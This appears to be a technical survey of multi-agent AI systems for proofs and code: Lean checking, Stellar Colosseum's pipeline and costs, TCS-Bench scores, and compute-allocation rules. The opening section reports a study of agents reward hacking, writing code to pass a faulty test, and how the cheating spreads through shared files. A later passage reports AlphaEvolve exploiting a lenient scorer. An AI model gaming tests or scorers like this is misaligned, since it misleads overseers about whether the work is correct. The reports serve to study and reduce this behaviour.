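Agents can also write code to pass a test instead of solving the problem, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how it spreads. Each programming problem had one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code that gave the output the test required. Agents in teams shared a file containing their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted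 or rejected.

Agreement among agents that have seen the same accepted solution is weak evidence that the solution is right. Working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If three agents each had an independent 4% chance of cheating, all three would cheat about once in 16,000 cases, but at 94% each, all three would cheat 83% of the time.

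Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the file still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no code was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings worked better. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after an honest agent named the faulty test and restated the rule, and 2 did after two warnings. However, once a cheat had been marked as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

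The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so these rates should not be applied directly to research. But research agents also share records, and their graders also accept some wrong work. A scaffold can limit the risk by keeping attempts separate until their candidates have been checked. When it records a failure for later agents, describing what was wrong is safer than sharing the rejected code.

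### What Lean does and does not check

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so its false acceptance rate for formal proofs is effectively zero. If one attempt in a thousand produces a valid Lean proof, Lean will identify it, so the fraction of problems solved equals coverage. Once Lean has accepted the ten-lemma proof, the 61% chance that it contains a wrong part no longer applies.

A Lean file can still be incomplete, because its author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or declare a claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Sorani and colleagues use a script to find both. A reviewer then needs to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it relies on and any axioms, because Lean checks the proof.

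The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match what the mathematician meant. It may omit a condition from the conclusion, or include an assumption that nothing can satisfy, which makes the theorem vacuously true. Lean's mathematical library also gives values to some expressions that mathematicians leave undefined, such as setting 1/0 equal to 0, and a carelessly written statement may be provable only because of such a convention.

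A mistake in a theorem's Lean statement takes the least work to fix before the agents start proving it. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate agent to compare the original theorem with its Lean version, including the assumptions, definitions and conclusion. This agent can report a mismatch but cannot edit the file, and other agents start on the proofs only after it has approved the statements. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. A misstated intermediate lemma wastes work but cannot make the final theorem false, because Lean still checks that the theorem follows.

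Yang and colleagues tried to automate the comparison for their 398 theorems. One model call translated each Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and other calls judged whether the two versions matched. The models also checked for trivial or empty statements. To pass each check, a statement needed approval from at least two of three calls to GPT-5.5 and at least two of three to Claude Opus 4.8. After up to five rounds of revision, 221 statements passed. The other 177 may include faithful statements that failed to compile or were wrongly rejected. The researchers call the 221 provisional because models that share a blind spot could approve the same bad translation.

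## How Stellar Colosseum divides its budget

Most research arguments start out in ordinary prose, and Lean can't check them until someone writes them in Lean. Stellar Colosseum, the many-agent system from Google Research, works on the prose. It uses model calls to compare strategies, split the best one into sections, prove the sections and look for errors at every stage. Lin and colleagues describe these stages in enough detail to estimate how the system divides its calls among them.

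### One problem from start to finish

One of the open problems that the system solved concerns shrinking large data sets. Finding the *k*-dimensional flat surface closest to a huge number of points takes much less computation if the points are replaced by a coreset. This is a small weighted sample that gives the total error for every possible surface to within a fraction ε, where a point's error is its distance from the surface raised to some power *p*. For *p* = 4, the smallest known coresets had about *k*²/ε⁴ points, ignoring constants and logarithms, and nobody knew whether smaller ones were possible.

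A problem passes through these stages:

| Stage | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy exploration | The problem, shared notes, and any earlier strategy or failed proof with its criticism | One strategy card, with a main route and up to two backups |
| Readiness gate | The card and the criticism of it | Permission to go on, a return to exploration, or rejection |
| Decomposition | The approved card and both reports on it | An outline of the proof and a dependency graph of its sections |
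| Section solving | One section's task and the document so far | The text of the section, with any gaps marked |
| Global verification | The original problem, the whole proof and the local reviews | Acceptance, or a list of defects and where they are |
| Revision | The proof, its outline and the list of defects | Revised sections or a revised outline, for another verification |

The coreset examples below are reconstructed from the published proof and are not a record of the run.

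In strategy exploration, parallel calls each draft a card that proposes a strategy. One might propose a new way of sampling the points, another a sharper analysis of the existing way, and a third a proof that no smaller sample can work. Each card lists the lemmas most likely to be false and the first hard obstacle. Another call, the falsifier, looks for flaws in the card, starting with its weakest central lemma, and suggests quick tests that could refute it. The falsifier is told to treat a program crash as missing evidence, not as a counterexample.

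The readiness gate then checks whether the strategy is firm enough to split into sections. The central lemma may still be unproved, but the card has to state it exactly and give a plausible way to prove or check it. If a gap could change the whole route, the gate sends the strategy back for more exploration. Smaller gaps become tasks in the plan. For example, "bound the number of points that survive one round of sampling" is specific enough to be a task, but "find a better way to count the points" is too vague.

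The decomposer might turn the approved strategy into five sections:

1. Bound the number of points that survive one round of sampling.
2. Work out the final sample size after repeated rounds, using section 1.
3. Show that the errors from all the rounds together stay within ε.
4. Shrink the data with an older method first, so that the final size does not depend on the original number of points.
5. Combine sections 2, 3 and 4 into the theorem.

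Work on sections 1, 3 and 4 can start at once. Section 2 has to wait for section 1, and section 5 has to wait for all the others.

The new idea, in Section 1, is a tighter bound on how many points survive each round. The existing method gives each of the *N* remaining points a score *τ* and keeps the point with probability min{1, *Nτ*²/*α*}, where *α* is roughly ε² and the scores add up to at most 2*k*. The older analysis moved 1/*α* outside the minimum, which gives a bound of about (*k*/*α*)√*N* surviving points. Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓp Subspace Approximation*, leave it inside and use min{1, *y*²} ≤ *y*. Each point then survives with probability at most *τ*√(*N*/*α*), so at most 2*k*√(*N*/*α*) points are left on average.

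In Section 2, the round is repeated until the bound stops falling. The bound stops falling at about *k*²/*α*² points in the older analysis and *k*²/*α* in the new one, so the sample size drops from about *k*²/ε⁴ to *k*²/ε². With ε = 0.1, the same sampling method needs a hundred times fewer points.

Before a section enters the document, a local reviewer checks it against its task and the earlier sections it relies on. If the section fails, the solvers try again using the failed text and the review, and the other sections stay unchanged. This saves work just as checking each lemma separately did in the ten-lemma example.

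A retry repeats the same task, so it cannot help when the section's lemma is false. Lin and colleagues suggest that the system could instead split the section or change its neighbours after repeated failures, but it does not yet do this.

The global verifier reads the whole finished proof, checking for problems such as a missing case, a definition that changes partway through or a conclusion that does not match the original question. Several reviews run in parallel, and one concrete fatal error is enough to reject the proof, however many reviews approve it. If 16 reviews each have an independent 20% chance of spotting a particular error, at least one will find it 97% of the time. But if each review also has a 5% chance of raising a false objection to a correct proof, 56% of correct proofs will draw at least one. The strict rule therefore catches more errors, but it also causes unnecessary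 revisions unless a later call dismisses the false objections.

After a rejection, the system revises the affected sections if the strategy still looks sound. Otherwise, it returns to exploration. Revision can make small changes to the outline, but its instructions forbid new sections and new strategies. A plan that lacks an essential lemma may therefore have to start again from exploration. The new round receives the failed proof, the verifier's objections, and shared notes on useful lemmas, relevant papers, observations, and the exact points where earlier approaches failed.

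### Turning 32 drafts into one

Most stages produce many candidates and have to reduce them to one. Colosseum combines them in steps, a method called tree aggregation. This avoids the very long input needed to put 32 strategies and their criticisms into a single call, and it can keep good parts of losing candidates that a vote would throw away.

On TCS-Bench, exploration uses a tree with widths of 32, 16, 8, 5 and 1. It starts with 32 drafts. Each of the next 16 calls takes five drafts at random, along with their criticisms, and writes one new strategy. Eight calls do the same with those 16 strategies, five calls do the same with the resulting eight, and a last call combines the resulting five. Each of the tree's 62 nodes produces a strategy with its own falsifier.

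The aggregating calls can merge compatible ideas or repair a flaw rather than just pick a winner. For every serious objection, they must drop, weaken or repair the claim, refute the objection with a mathematical reason, or pass the objection on unresolved.

The draws are independent, so two calls may read the same candidate. If a level has *m* candidates and each of the *m*(next) calls at the next level reads *k* of them, any one call reads a given candidate with probability *k*/*m*. Therefore:

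- expected number of times a candidate is read = *m*(next) · *k* / *m*
- chance that nobody reads it = (1 − *k*/*m*)^*m*(next)

For this tree, with *k* = 5:

| Step | Expected readings per candidate | Chance of going unread |
|---|---|---|
| 32 to 16 | 2.5 | 6.6% |
| 16 to 8 | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| 8 to 5 | 3.125 | 0.7% |
| 5 to 1 | 1 | 0% |

On average, about two of the 32 first drafts are never read. Others are read once and then lost in a later step, so just under 8% of first drafts have no path to the final strategy. This matters most for an idea that only one draft contains. If two drafts contain it, the chance that both go unread in the first step is 0.4%. Distributing the drafts evenly would avoid the problem without adding readings, because 80 readings are enough to read every draft at least twice.

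The overlap uses more input. Calls across the whole tree read candidates 150 times in total, compared with 32 if one call read every draft. If a strategy and its criticism take 4,000 tokens, the total is 600,000 tokens instead of 128,000, though no single call reads more than about 20,000.

A call can also discard an unusual idea after reading it. If four of the five strategies in a group are variants of one approach, the call may keep that approach and drop the fifth strategy. Lin and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest grouping strategies by their main idea and developing each group separately. They have tried this only in preliminary runs.

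### How many calls one proof takes

Colosseum's paper gives the sizes of the trees but no totals for calls, tokens or money. A rough count for a proof with five sections needs some assumptions:

- Every node in a tree takes one call to write a candidate and one to attack it.
- The readiness gate takes a single call.
- The falsifier attached to a section's final version also serves as its local reviewer.
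- Everything passes the first time.

Exploration uses the 62-node tree, and every later stage uses a 30-node tree with widths of 16, 8, 5 and 1.

| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Strategy exploration (62 nodes) | 124 |
| Readiness gate | 1 |
| Decomposition (30 nodes) | 60 |
| Five sections (30 nodes each) | 300 |
| Global verification (30 nodes) | 60 |
| **Total** | **545** |

More than half of these calls (303) only look for defects. At the earlier example price of $1.40 per long call, the proof would cost about $760, but Gemini models have their own prices and many of the calls are probably shorter.

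The total could easily be much higher in practice. A second try at one section adds 60 calls, and revising one section and verifying the proof again adds 120. If the verifier rejects the whole strategy, the next round may take as many calls as the first. The total could also be lower, because the system can skip the full tree for easy sections.

The researchers fix the widths of the trees and the sample sizes before a run begins. A routine calculation can therefore get 16 drafts, as many as the hardest lemma in the proof, unless the system treats the calculation as easy. The system makes extra calls for failed parts through retries and new rounds, but it does not stop a tree early when its drafts agree. Lin and colleagues list adaptive allocation as future work, which would shift computation during a run.

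### Scores on TCS-Bench

Paparas and colleagues built TCS-Bench from papers published between 2020 and 2026 at FOCS, STOC and SODA, three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. A program found the formal statements in each paper, and a language model identified which statements each proof uses. For each of the 300 tasks, the researchers cut the paper off where the target proof begins, removed the other proofs, and hid every other statement that is level with the target or beyond it in the dependency graph. They then shortened the remaining text to at most 10,000 tokens. Solvers must not consult the paper or any other outside source.

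The grader is the verifier described earlier, which agreed with experts on more than 90% of labelled proofs. It runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash. The researchers tuned its prompt on theorems outside the benchmark using GEPA, a method for improving prompts automatically.

| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink alone | 52.0% |
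| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% |
| Colosseum running on Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
| Colosseum running on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| Selection between the two Colosseum runs | 71.0% |
| Perfect selection between the two runs | 77.3% |

Opus 5's score mostly reflects a token limit. It used up its 128,000 tokens on 162 tasks without giving an answer. It answered about 71% of the other 138 correctly, though those 138 tasks were probably easier.

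With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scaffold raised the number of theorems proved from 91 to 162, but the first score comes from one call per theorem and the second from what may be more than 500. Lin and colleagues did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same number of calls in a simpler arrangement, such as many separate proofs with a critic to choose between them, though researchers have run call-matched tests on other scaffolds. Lin and colleagues also did not remove one component at a time, as Dang and colleagues did with their Momus pipeline, to see whether the gain depends on the readiness gate, the dependency graph or the tree. Gemini 3.7 Flash has no score without the scaffold, so the scaffold's effect on that model is unknown.

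Colosseum with selection leads GPT-5.6 Pro by only nine theorems, 213 to 204. That gap would be statistically significant only if the two systems' results differed on fewer than about 20 theorems. They very probably differed on far more, since the two Colosseum runs differed from each other on 137. The comparison does suggest that a many-agent scaffold around weaker models can roughly match a stronger model working alone. Without costs for either, we can't tell which is better value for money.

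Random grading errors cannot explain the main gains. If the grader misjudges 10% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones, the true gaps between systems are 25% larger than the measured ones. A systematic bias toward one model's style of proof would be more serious. The grader is a Gemini model that marks proofs by other Gemini models and by their competitors. Lin and Woodruff, who led the work on Colosseum, also helped to create TCS-Bench. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong, but a test by an independent group with a different grader would be much stronger evidence, especially for a lead of three points.

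The theorems' proofs had also been published, and models may have seen some of them in training, which could inflate every score in the table. This is another reason the results are weaker evidence of performance on open problems than of differences between systems.

### Choosing between two proofs

The increase from about 55% to 71% comes from running the whole system twice, with different models, and choosing one of the two proofs. For each theorem, Gemini 3.7 Flash writes eight independent critiques of the proof from the Gemini 3.1 Pro run. If Flash marks the proof correct in at least five of them, the system submits it. Otherwise, the system submits the proof from the Flash run without testing it the same way.

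The published scores are enough to work out how often the two runs succeeded on the same theorems:

| | Flash run right | Flash run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pro run right** | 95 | 67 |
| **Pro run wrong** | 70 | 68 |

Selection matters only for the 137 theorems that exactly one run proved. The rule found the right proof for 118 of them, or 86%. Choosing at random would have given an overall score of about 54.5%.

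At least one run was right on 232 theorems, or 77.3%. If the two runs had failed independently, both would have failed on 0.46 × 0.45 = 20.7% of theorems, and at least one would have been right on 79.3%. The runs therefore failed almost independently, with a correlation of about 0.08. Random grading errors lower the measured correlation, but correcting for a 10% error rate would raise it only to about 0.12.

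This is surprising given how often different models make the same mistakes on other tests. Using two models may be the reason, but two runs with the same model might also prove quite different theorems because Colosseum makes so many random choices. Lin and colleagues do not report a second run with either model, so the 71% does not show how much of the gain depends on having two models.

The choice of critic has a clearer effect. Using only the verifier inside the Gemini 3.1 Pro run to decide when to switch to the other proof gives 64.7%, 19 theorems fewer than with Flash's critiques. Eight critiques add only 1.5% to the estimated 545 calls of a single run, while the second run roughly doubles the number of calls.

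Paparas and colleagues describe in more detail an earlier version of the experiment, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the second model. The Flash run proved 46.7% of the theorems, and selection gave 67.7%. The selection rule also switched to Flash's proof whenever the Pro run's verifier did not certify Pro's proof. This step alone raised the score from 54.0% to 63.7%. On another 47 theorems, the rule chose Flash's proof because of the critiques, even though the verifier had approved Pro's. Flash's proof was correct on 21 of these and Pro's on nine, a net gain of 12 theorems that accounts for the rest of the improvement.

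In this version the system submitted Pro's proof for 167 theorems, and 84% of those proofs were correct. For the other 133 it fell back on Flash's proof, and only 47% were correct. On an open problem, an expert's time would be much better spent checking proofs that survived the critiques than fallback proofs, and a system allowed to give no answer could withhold the fallback proofs.

Flash was better at judging Pro's proofs than Pro was at judging Flash's. Flash's critiques ranked a random correct proof by Pro above a random incorrect one 85% of the time, while Pro's critiques of Flash's proofs did so 64% of the time. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the critic, the 85% rose to 90%. The researchers chose which model would judge the other by testing both directions on TCS-Bench itself, so the reported score may be a little higher than the same rule would achieve on new theorems. In the earlier version,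 the exact cutoff hardly affected the score, which stayed between 67.3% and 67.7% for every cutoff from zero to five of the eight critiques.

### Programming problems

Lin and colleagues also tried the system on 222 of the harder problems from programming contests held on the website Codeforces between April and October 2025. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test.

The stages stay the same, except that the last section of the plan is a C++ program. For one problem, the plan had four mathematical or algorithmic sections followed by the program, and each section depended on the one before it. Only the drafts within each section could run in parallel, so the dependency graph saved no time.

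With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system solved 213 problems without a testing tool and 218 with it. The tool compiles each program, runs it on the public examples and on extra inputs written by the model, and reports failures, running time and memory use. It is the only component the researchers switched on and off, and its value is uncertain because, even if the system with the tool solved the same 213 problems plus five more, the difference could be due to chance.

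The researchers convert the results into unofficial ratings of 3,918 and 4,263 on a scale like that of Codeforces. Because so few problems remained unsolved, five more successes added 345 points. The test shows that a system designed for proofs can also write correct programs, but there is no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without the scaffold to show whether a simpler system would do as well.

### New theorems

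Colosseum contributed to five new results in theoretical computer science, including the coreset theorem. It found the proof for powers *p* above 2 automatically, and the researchers checked and edited it. For powers below 2, the researchers also relied on their own work and on a scaffold running GPT-5.6 Sol.

*The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (2026), by the same three researchers, settles a conjecture by assuming another one, the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis. The problem is to fit data using as few variables as possible. Known efficient algorithms use extra variables, and the number they need grows in proportion to the condition number, a measure of how unevenly the data respond to changes in different variables. The paper proves that, if the hypothesis holds, no efficient algorithm can reduce this growth to a smaller power of the condition number. The hypothesis is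 that it is hard to tell whether a network contains a small group of points with few links to the rest. The proof turns a network into a fitting problem so that an algorithm that beat the barrier could also tell whether the network contains such a group.

The other three results are more specialised:

- Search engines can represent a document by many vectors or by one. A new lower bound shows how long a single vector has to be to do the work of many, and it nearly matches the best known construction.
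- A method for compressing vectors no longer needs its second stage, which reduces the leading constant in its error bound by a factor of about 5.9.
- A new lower bound on the cost of one way to compute running totals is within a small factor of the best known method.

A problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth tested how long a proof Colosseum could write. The problem concerns a cube of *m*³ points with arrows in three directions that wrap around at the edges. The task is to divide the arrows into three loops that each visit every point exactly once. A simple rule for even *m* had passed computer checks up to *m* = 2,000, but nobody had proved that it always works. Colosseum wrote a 46-page proof for that rule and a 75-page proof for a second one. The general proof is long because it has to handle the rules' many boundary exceptions together. Google (2026) reports that Lean has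 verified proofs of more than 40 pages for Knuth's problem. Google has also built the workflow into Teamwork, its framework for teams of agents that work for hours or days.

These theorems are better evidence of research ability than the benchmark scores, because there was no published proof to remember. Lin and colleagues list the problems the system helped solve, but not all those it attempted, so we can't calculate a success rate. They also don't report how many calls each proof took.

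The longest search the researchers describe was on Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, they gave the problem to Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system arrived at the main structure of OpenAI's argument and produced a 22-page draft that aims for an explicit bound. With the trees used on TCS-Bench, 15 rounds would take about 1,875 calls before the system wrote any sections, and the trees for open problems can be more than three times as wide.

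Lin and colleagues credit the shared notes, which carried partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. That is plausible, given how much worse RMA performed when Zhao and colleagues removed its records. But this was a single run on a problem whose answer the researchers already knew, and they did not repeat it without the notes. Fifteen separate first rounds, each given only the problem, would have been a useful comparison.

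## Deciding where the next attempt goes

Stellar Colosseum fixes the size of its trees before a run begins. A scaffold can instead use earlier results to choose where each attempt goes. The best choice depends on whether each success has value on its own or only the complete set does.

### Three separate problems

Suppose an agent is working on three unrelated problems, and each solution is worth the same. An attempt has a 50% chance of solving the first problem, a 10% chance of solving the second and a 1% chance of solving the third. The agent can make 20 attempts and has to divide them in advance, because they will all run in parallel.

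An extra attempt at a problem helps only if the *k* attempts already planned for it all fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. It then succeeds with probability *p*, so if an attempt costs *c*, the next one should go to the problem with the largest value of:

- expected gain per unit of cost = *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* / *c*

The first attempt at the 50% problem adds 0.5 expected solutions, and each later attempt adds half as much as the one before, so a sixth adds only 0.016. The first attempt at the 10% problem adds 0.1, and each later attempt adds a tenth less than the one before, so the fifteenth still adds 0.023. The first attempt at the 1% problem adds 0.01. If all attempts use the same share of the budget, the best division of 20 attempts is therefore 5 on the 50% problem, 15 on the 10% problem and none on the 1% problem. The 1% problem would get its first attempt only if the budget allowed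 at least 29 attempts.

Most of the budget is best spent on problems of medium difficulty. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing inference compute among problems and found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest problems the most attempts. That is sensible when the budget is large enough to make every problem solvable, but wasteful when many problems are out of reach. Bae replayed stored attempts, mostly from older models, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. On benchmarks that the models mostly solved, the best of these methods captured at least half of the possible gain over dividing attempts equally. On benchmarks they mostly failed, it captured at most 13%, even with the true value of *p* for every problem.

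### Three lemmas of one proof

Suppose the three problems are lemmas in one proof, and the proof is worthless if any of them is missing. The division 5, 15 and 0 can never produce a proof. The chance of a complete proof is the product of the three coverages, so the next attempt should go to the lemma whose coverage it raises by the largest factor. A fourth attempt at the 50% lemma raises its coverage from 87.5% to 93.75%, a factor of 1.07. A tenth attempt at the 1% lemma raises its coverage from 8.6% to 9.6%, a factor of 1.11. The best division is 3, 7 and 10, with half the budget on the hardest lemma.

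| Attempts at the 50%, 10% and 1% problems | Average number solved | Chance of solving all three |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 15, 0 | 1.76 | 0% |
| 7, 7, 6 | 1.57 | 3.0% |
| 3, 7, 10 | 1.49 | 4.4% |

With 200 attempts, about 157 should go to the hardest lemma, and the chance of a complete proof rises to 77%.

If the agent has a perfect check and makes its attempts one at a time, it no longer has to choose between the two goals. It can work on the easiest unsolved problem until it succeeds and then move on to the next. With 20 attempts, it solves 1.94 problems on average and solves all three 9.0% of the time. Both figures are higher than those in any row of the table.

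Any other order would give the same 9.0%, because the three lemmas need the same total number of attempts whichever comes first. The order matters once the agent can give up. If the hardest lemma might be false, the agent should start there, since work on the other two is wasted if that lemma fails.

### When to stop trying

On an open problem, the agent has to estimate *p* from its failures. Suppose that, before the first attempt, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. Averaged over those values, the probability of *k* failures in a row is 1/(*k* + 1), and the probability of *k* failures followed by a success is 1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives:

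- expected chance of success after *k* failures = 1/(*k* + 2)

The estimate starts at 50%, drops to 33% after one failure and is 8.3% after ten.

If a proof of the lemma is worth *V*, another attempt is worth its cost as long as *V*/(*k* + 2) is greater than *c*. The estimate falls with every failure, so once an attempt is not worth its cost, no later one will be. For a lemma worth $100 and attempts that cost $1.40 each, the agent should give up after 70 failures, when it has spent $98.

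Seventy failures is far too many to allow if the lemma may be false. The calculation treats all values of *p* as equally likely and gives no special weight to *p* = 0, the case where the lemma is false. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the lemma is false, and that otherwise every *p* is equally likely. The expected chance of success after *k* failures is then 1/(*k* + 2)², and the agent should give up after 7 failures instead of 70. Because the stopping point depends heavily on how likely the lemma was to be true at the start, there is good reason to use a few of the early attempts to look for a counterexample.

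Both versions of the rule assume that every attempt starts from scratch. If a failed attempt leaves a useful partial result, the next one may have a better chance of success than the last, and an agent following the rule will stop too early.

An agent with several problems to choose from should compare the expected chance of success per dollar on each. If it starts with the same prior for each, the problem with the fewest failures always looks best, so the agent rotates through them. Bae points out that doing better than this requires information that distinguishes the problems, such as a score for unfinished work or another model's record on them.

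### Successive halving and bandit rules

Successive halving suits a search with many possible routes, if the scaffold can score unfinished work:

1. Give each of 16 routes one unit of computation.
2. Score the results and drop the lower half.
3. Give each remaining route twice as much as it got in the previous round.
4. Score and drop again, and continue until one route is left.

Each of the four rounds uses 16 units, for a total of 64. The winning route gets 15 of these, while an equal division would give every route four.

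The method needs a score that ranks unfinished routes correctly. If the best route has an 80% chance of surviving each cut, it survives all four cuts only 41% of the time. A route that starts by building a new definition may look worse at first than one that quickly proves some easy lemmas. If the only signal is that no route has produced a proof yet, the scaffold drops routes at random.

Bandit rules reconsider the choice after every attempt and never drop a route for good. They take their name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines has to learn which pays best while playing. One such rule, the upper confidence bound, works as follows:

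1. Try each route once.
2. For each route, take its average score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the number of attempts made on all routes and *n* is the number made on this one.
3. Try the route with the highest total, update the figures and repeat.

The added term is large for routes with few attempts. After 20 attempts, a route that succeeded 6 times out of 15 has a total of 1.03, and one that succeeded once out of 5 has 1.29. The next attempt goes to the second route, even though its success rate is lower, because less is known about it.

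Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. For each problem, the scaffold draws a random value of *p*, weighted by how likely each value is given the evidence, and then tries the problem with the highest draw. Under the uniform starting assumption, a problem with five failures gets a higher draw than an untouched one one time in seven. Old problems therefore still get some attempts, but fewer as their failures accumulate.

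Both rules need a success signal after each attempt. Standard versions try to collect as many successes as possible, but a theorem has to be proved only once, so the scaffold must remove solved problems from the list. A false acceptance then permanently removes a problem that is still open. If the scaffold instead chooses between routes by average score, false acceptances make it send more attempts to whichever route produces the most convincing wrong proofs.

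### Searching trees of partial solutions

REBASE, or reward-balanced search, divides a budget among partial solutions to one problem. A model generates several first steps, and a scoring model rates each. The scaffold then allocates the next continuations in proportion to e^(*score*/*T*), where *T* controls how strongly the scores count. The scoring and allocation repeat until the solutions are complete. The scaffold then chooses the final answer by score or by a vote weighted by score.

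Suppose three partial solutions score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and there are 20 continuations to share. With *T* = 0.2 they get 13, 5 and 2, and with *T* = 1 they get 8, 7 and 5. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the allocation, so a scoring model that overrates every solution by the same amount does no harm here. A scoring model that exaggerates the differences between solutions does cause harm. If the same three solutions scored 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, the first would get 17 continuations at *T* = 0.2 and the third would get none. A high *T* reduces the effect of such exaggeration.

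A proof plan has a more complicated structure than a chain of steps, because a theorem needs only one strategy that works, while a strategy needs all of its subgoals. Monte Carlo tree search can handle both kinds of branch:

1. Start at the theorem and move down. Among alternative strategies, follow the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Among the subgoals of a strategy, follow the one that looks least likely to be proved.
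2. On reaching a part of the tree that is still unexplored, ask the model to prove the subgoal or split it further.
3. Check the result, or estimate the chance that the subgoal can be proved.
4. Update the estimates on the way back up. A strategy's chance is the product of the chances of its subgoals, if they are independent, and a simple estimate for the theorem is the chance of its best strategy.

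Averaging the subgoals' probabilities in the last step, instead of multiplying them, would send attempts to the wrong strategy. A strategy with subgoals at 90%, 90% and 10% has an average of 63% but only an 8.1% chance of working. A strategy with two subgoals at 50% has a lower average but a 25% chance of working.

Small errors in the estimates also multiply. A strategy with ten subgoals, each with a 70% chance of success, works 2.8% of the time. If the model's estimate for each subgoal is 80%, its estimate for the whole strategy is 10.7%, nearly four times too high. With two subgoals, the same error would raise the estimate only from 49% to 64%. Optimistic scoring therefore favours plans with many parts.

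### Evolutionary selection

AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025), a system for finding better algorithms, searches among complete programs. It starts with a working program and its score. In each cycle, the scaffold picks earlier programs from a database, favouring promising ones, and shows them to a language model. The model proposes a change, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the result goes into the database. Variety in the database matters because a program with a middling score may contain an idea that later improves a better one.

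Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The system suits problems that ask for an object with a measurable property, such as a dense packing of circles. There is no comparable measure of how close an unfinished proof is to being right.

Evolutionary search is very good at finding weaknesses in the scoring program. The blog post *math discovery at scale*, by a mathematician who worked on the experiments, describes a search for polygons in which every corner is equidistant from four others. The scoring program at first accepted distances that were only approximately equal, and AlphaEvolve found ways to exploit this kind of tolerance without solving the intended problem. Successful exploits earn high scores and become the starting points for later programs, so a loose scoring program can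 redirect the whole search. It therefore needs stricter arithmetic, or a separate exact check on the best results.

Bandit rules can also choose between whole evolutionary runs. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) tests this on three geometry problems from AlphaEvolve, with ten repetitions for each combination of model and method. It measures computation in arithmetic operations instead of model calls. The same number of calls can need very different amounts of computation, depending on model size and how much earlier text each call can reuse from the cache.

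### Adaptive and fixed allocation at equal cost

Bae compared three adaptive rules, including Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound, with taking turns among unsolved problems. Every method had the same number of attempts and a perfect checker. Adaptive rules that started with the same assumptions about every problem never beat taking turns by more than 0.3 percentage points.

The rules did much better when they started from a related model's success rates on the same problems. On the hardest set, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, Thompson sampling raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%. The three rules differed little when those starting rates were good. When Bae measured the budget by output length instead of number of attempts, the gain held or grew, because correct answers tended to be shorter than wrong ones.

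Bae then added noise to the other model's record to see how accurate it had to be. With Thompson sampling, the gain disappeared once the rank correlation between the record and the true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. (A correlation of 1 means the two orderings of the problems are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.) A new problem has no such record, so Bae asked Gemini and Claude to judge difficulty from the text alone. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40 with the weakest models' success rates, and using them gained at most 1.7 points. The judgements correlated much better with the strongest model's success rates, at 0.77 to 0.81, so judging difficulty from the text may be more useful when the solver is strong.

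Bad information can make an adaptive rule worse than taking turns among the problems. On fresh attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taking turns solved 91% of the problems. When the adaptive rules started from a larger model's record, Thompson sampling solved 4.2 percentage points fewer and the upper confidence bound rule solved 10.9 points fewer. Nearly all the remaining gains were on a few hard problems, and both rules made fewer attempts on those problems because of the record. Blending the record with a common starting belief removed the loss for Thompson sampling.

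The check also has to be strict. With a false acceptance rate of 2%, the gain on the hard sets fell by about 40%, and at 5% it almost vanished. Fewer than one in ten attempts on these sets is right, so wrong acceptances quickly remove unsolved problems from the list. The graders from the Ramanujan Challenge, with false acceptance rates of 6 to 12%, would be too lenient here.

An allocation rule can also be learned. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a classifier to predict how much computation to give each question under a limited total budget. With three models, this method scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher than dividing the budget equally.

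Both tests divide a budget among separate problems with known answers, so they are weak evidence about how to divide one among the lemmas of a single open theorem, where a hard lemma can't simply be skipped. Bae also leaves open whether the gains would be as large with the strongest current models.

### Retry, revise or start again

QED, an open-source scaffold for mathematical proofs, makes the decision with a model call instead of a formula. After a failed check, a call known as the regulator reads the report and chooses one of three actions, as An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe:

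| Diagnosis | Next action |
|---|---|
| The plan is sound but the proof has errors | Revise the proof and keep the plan |
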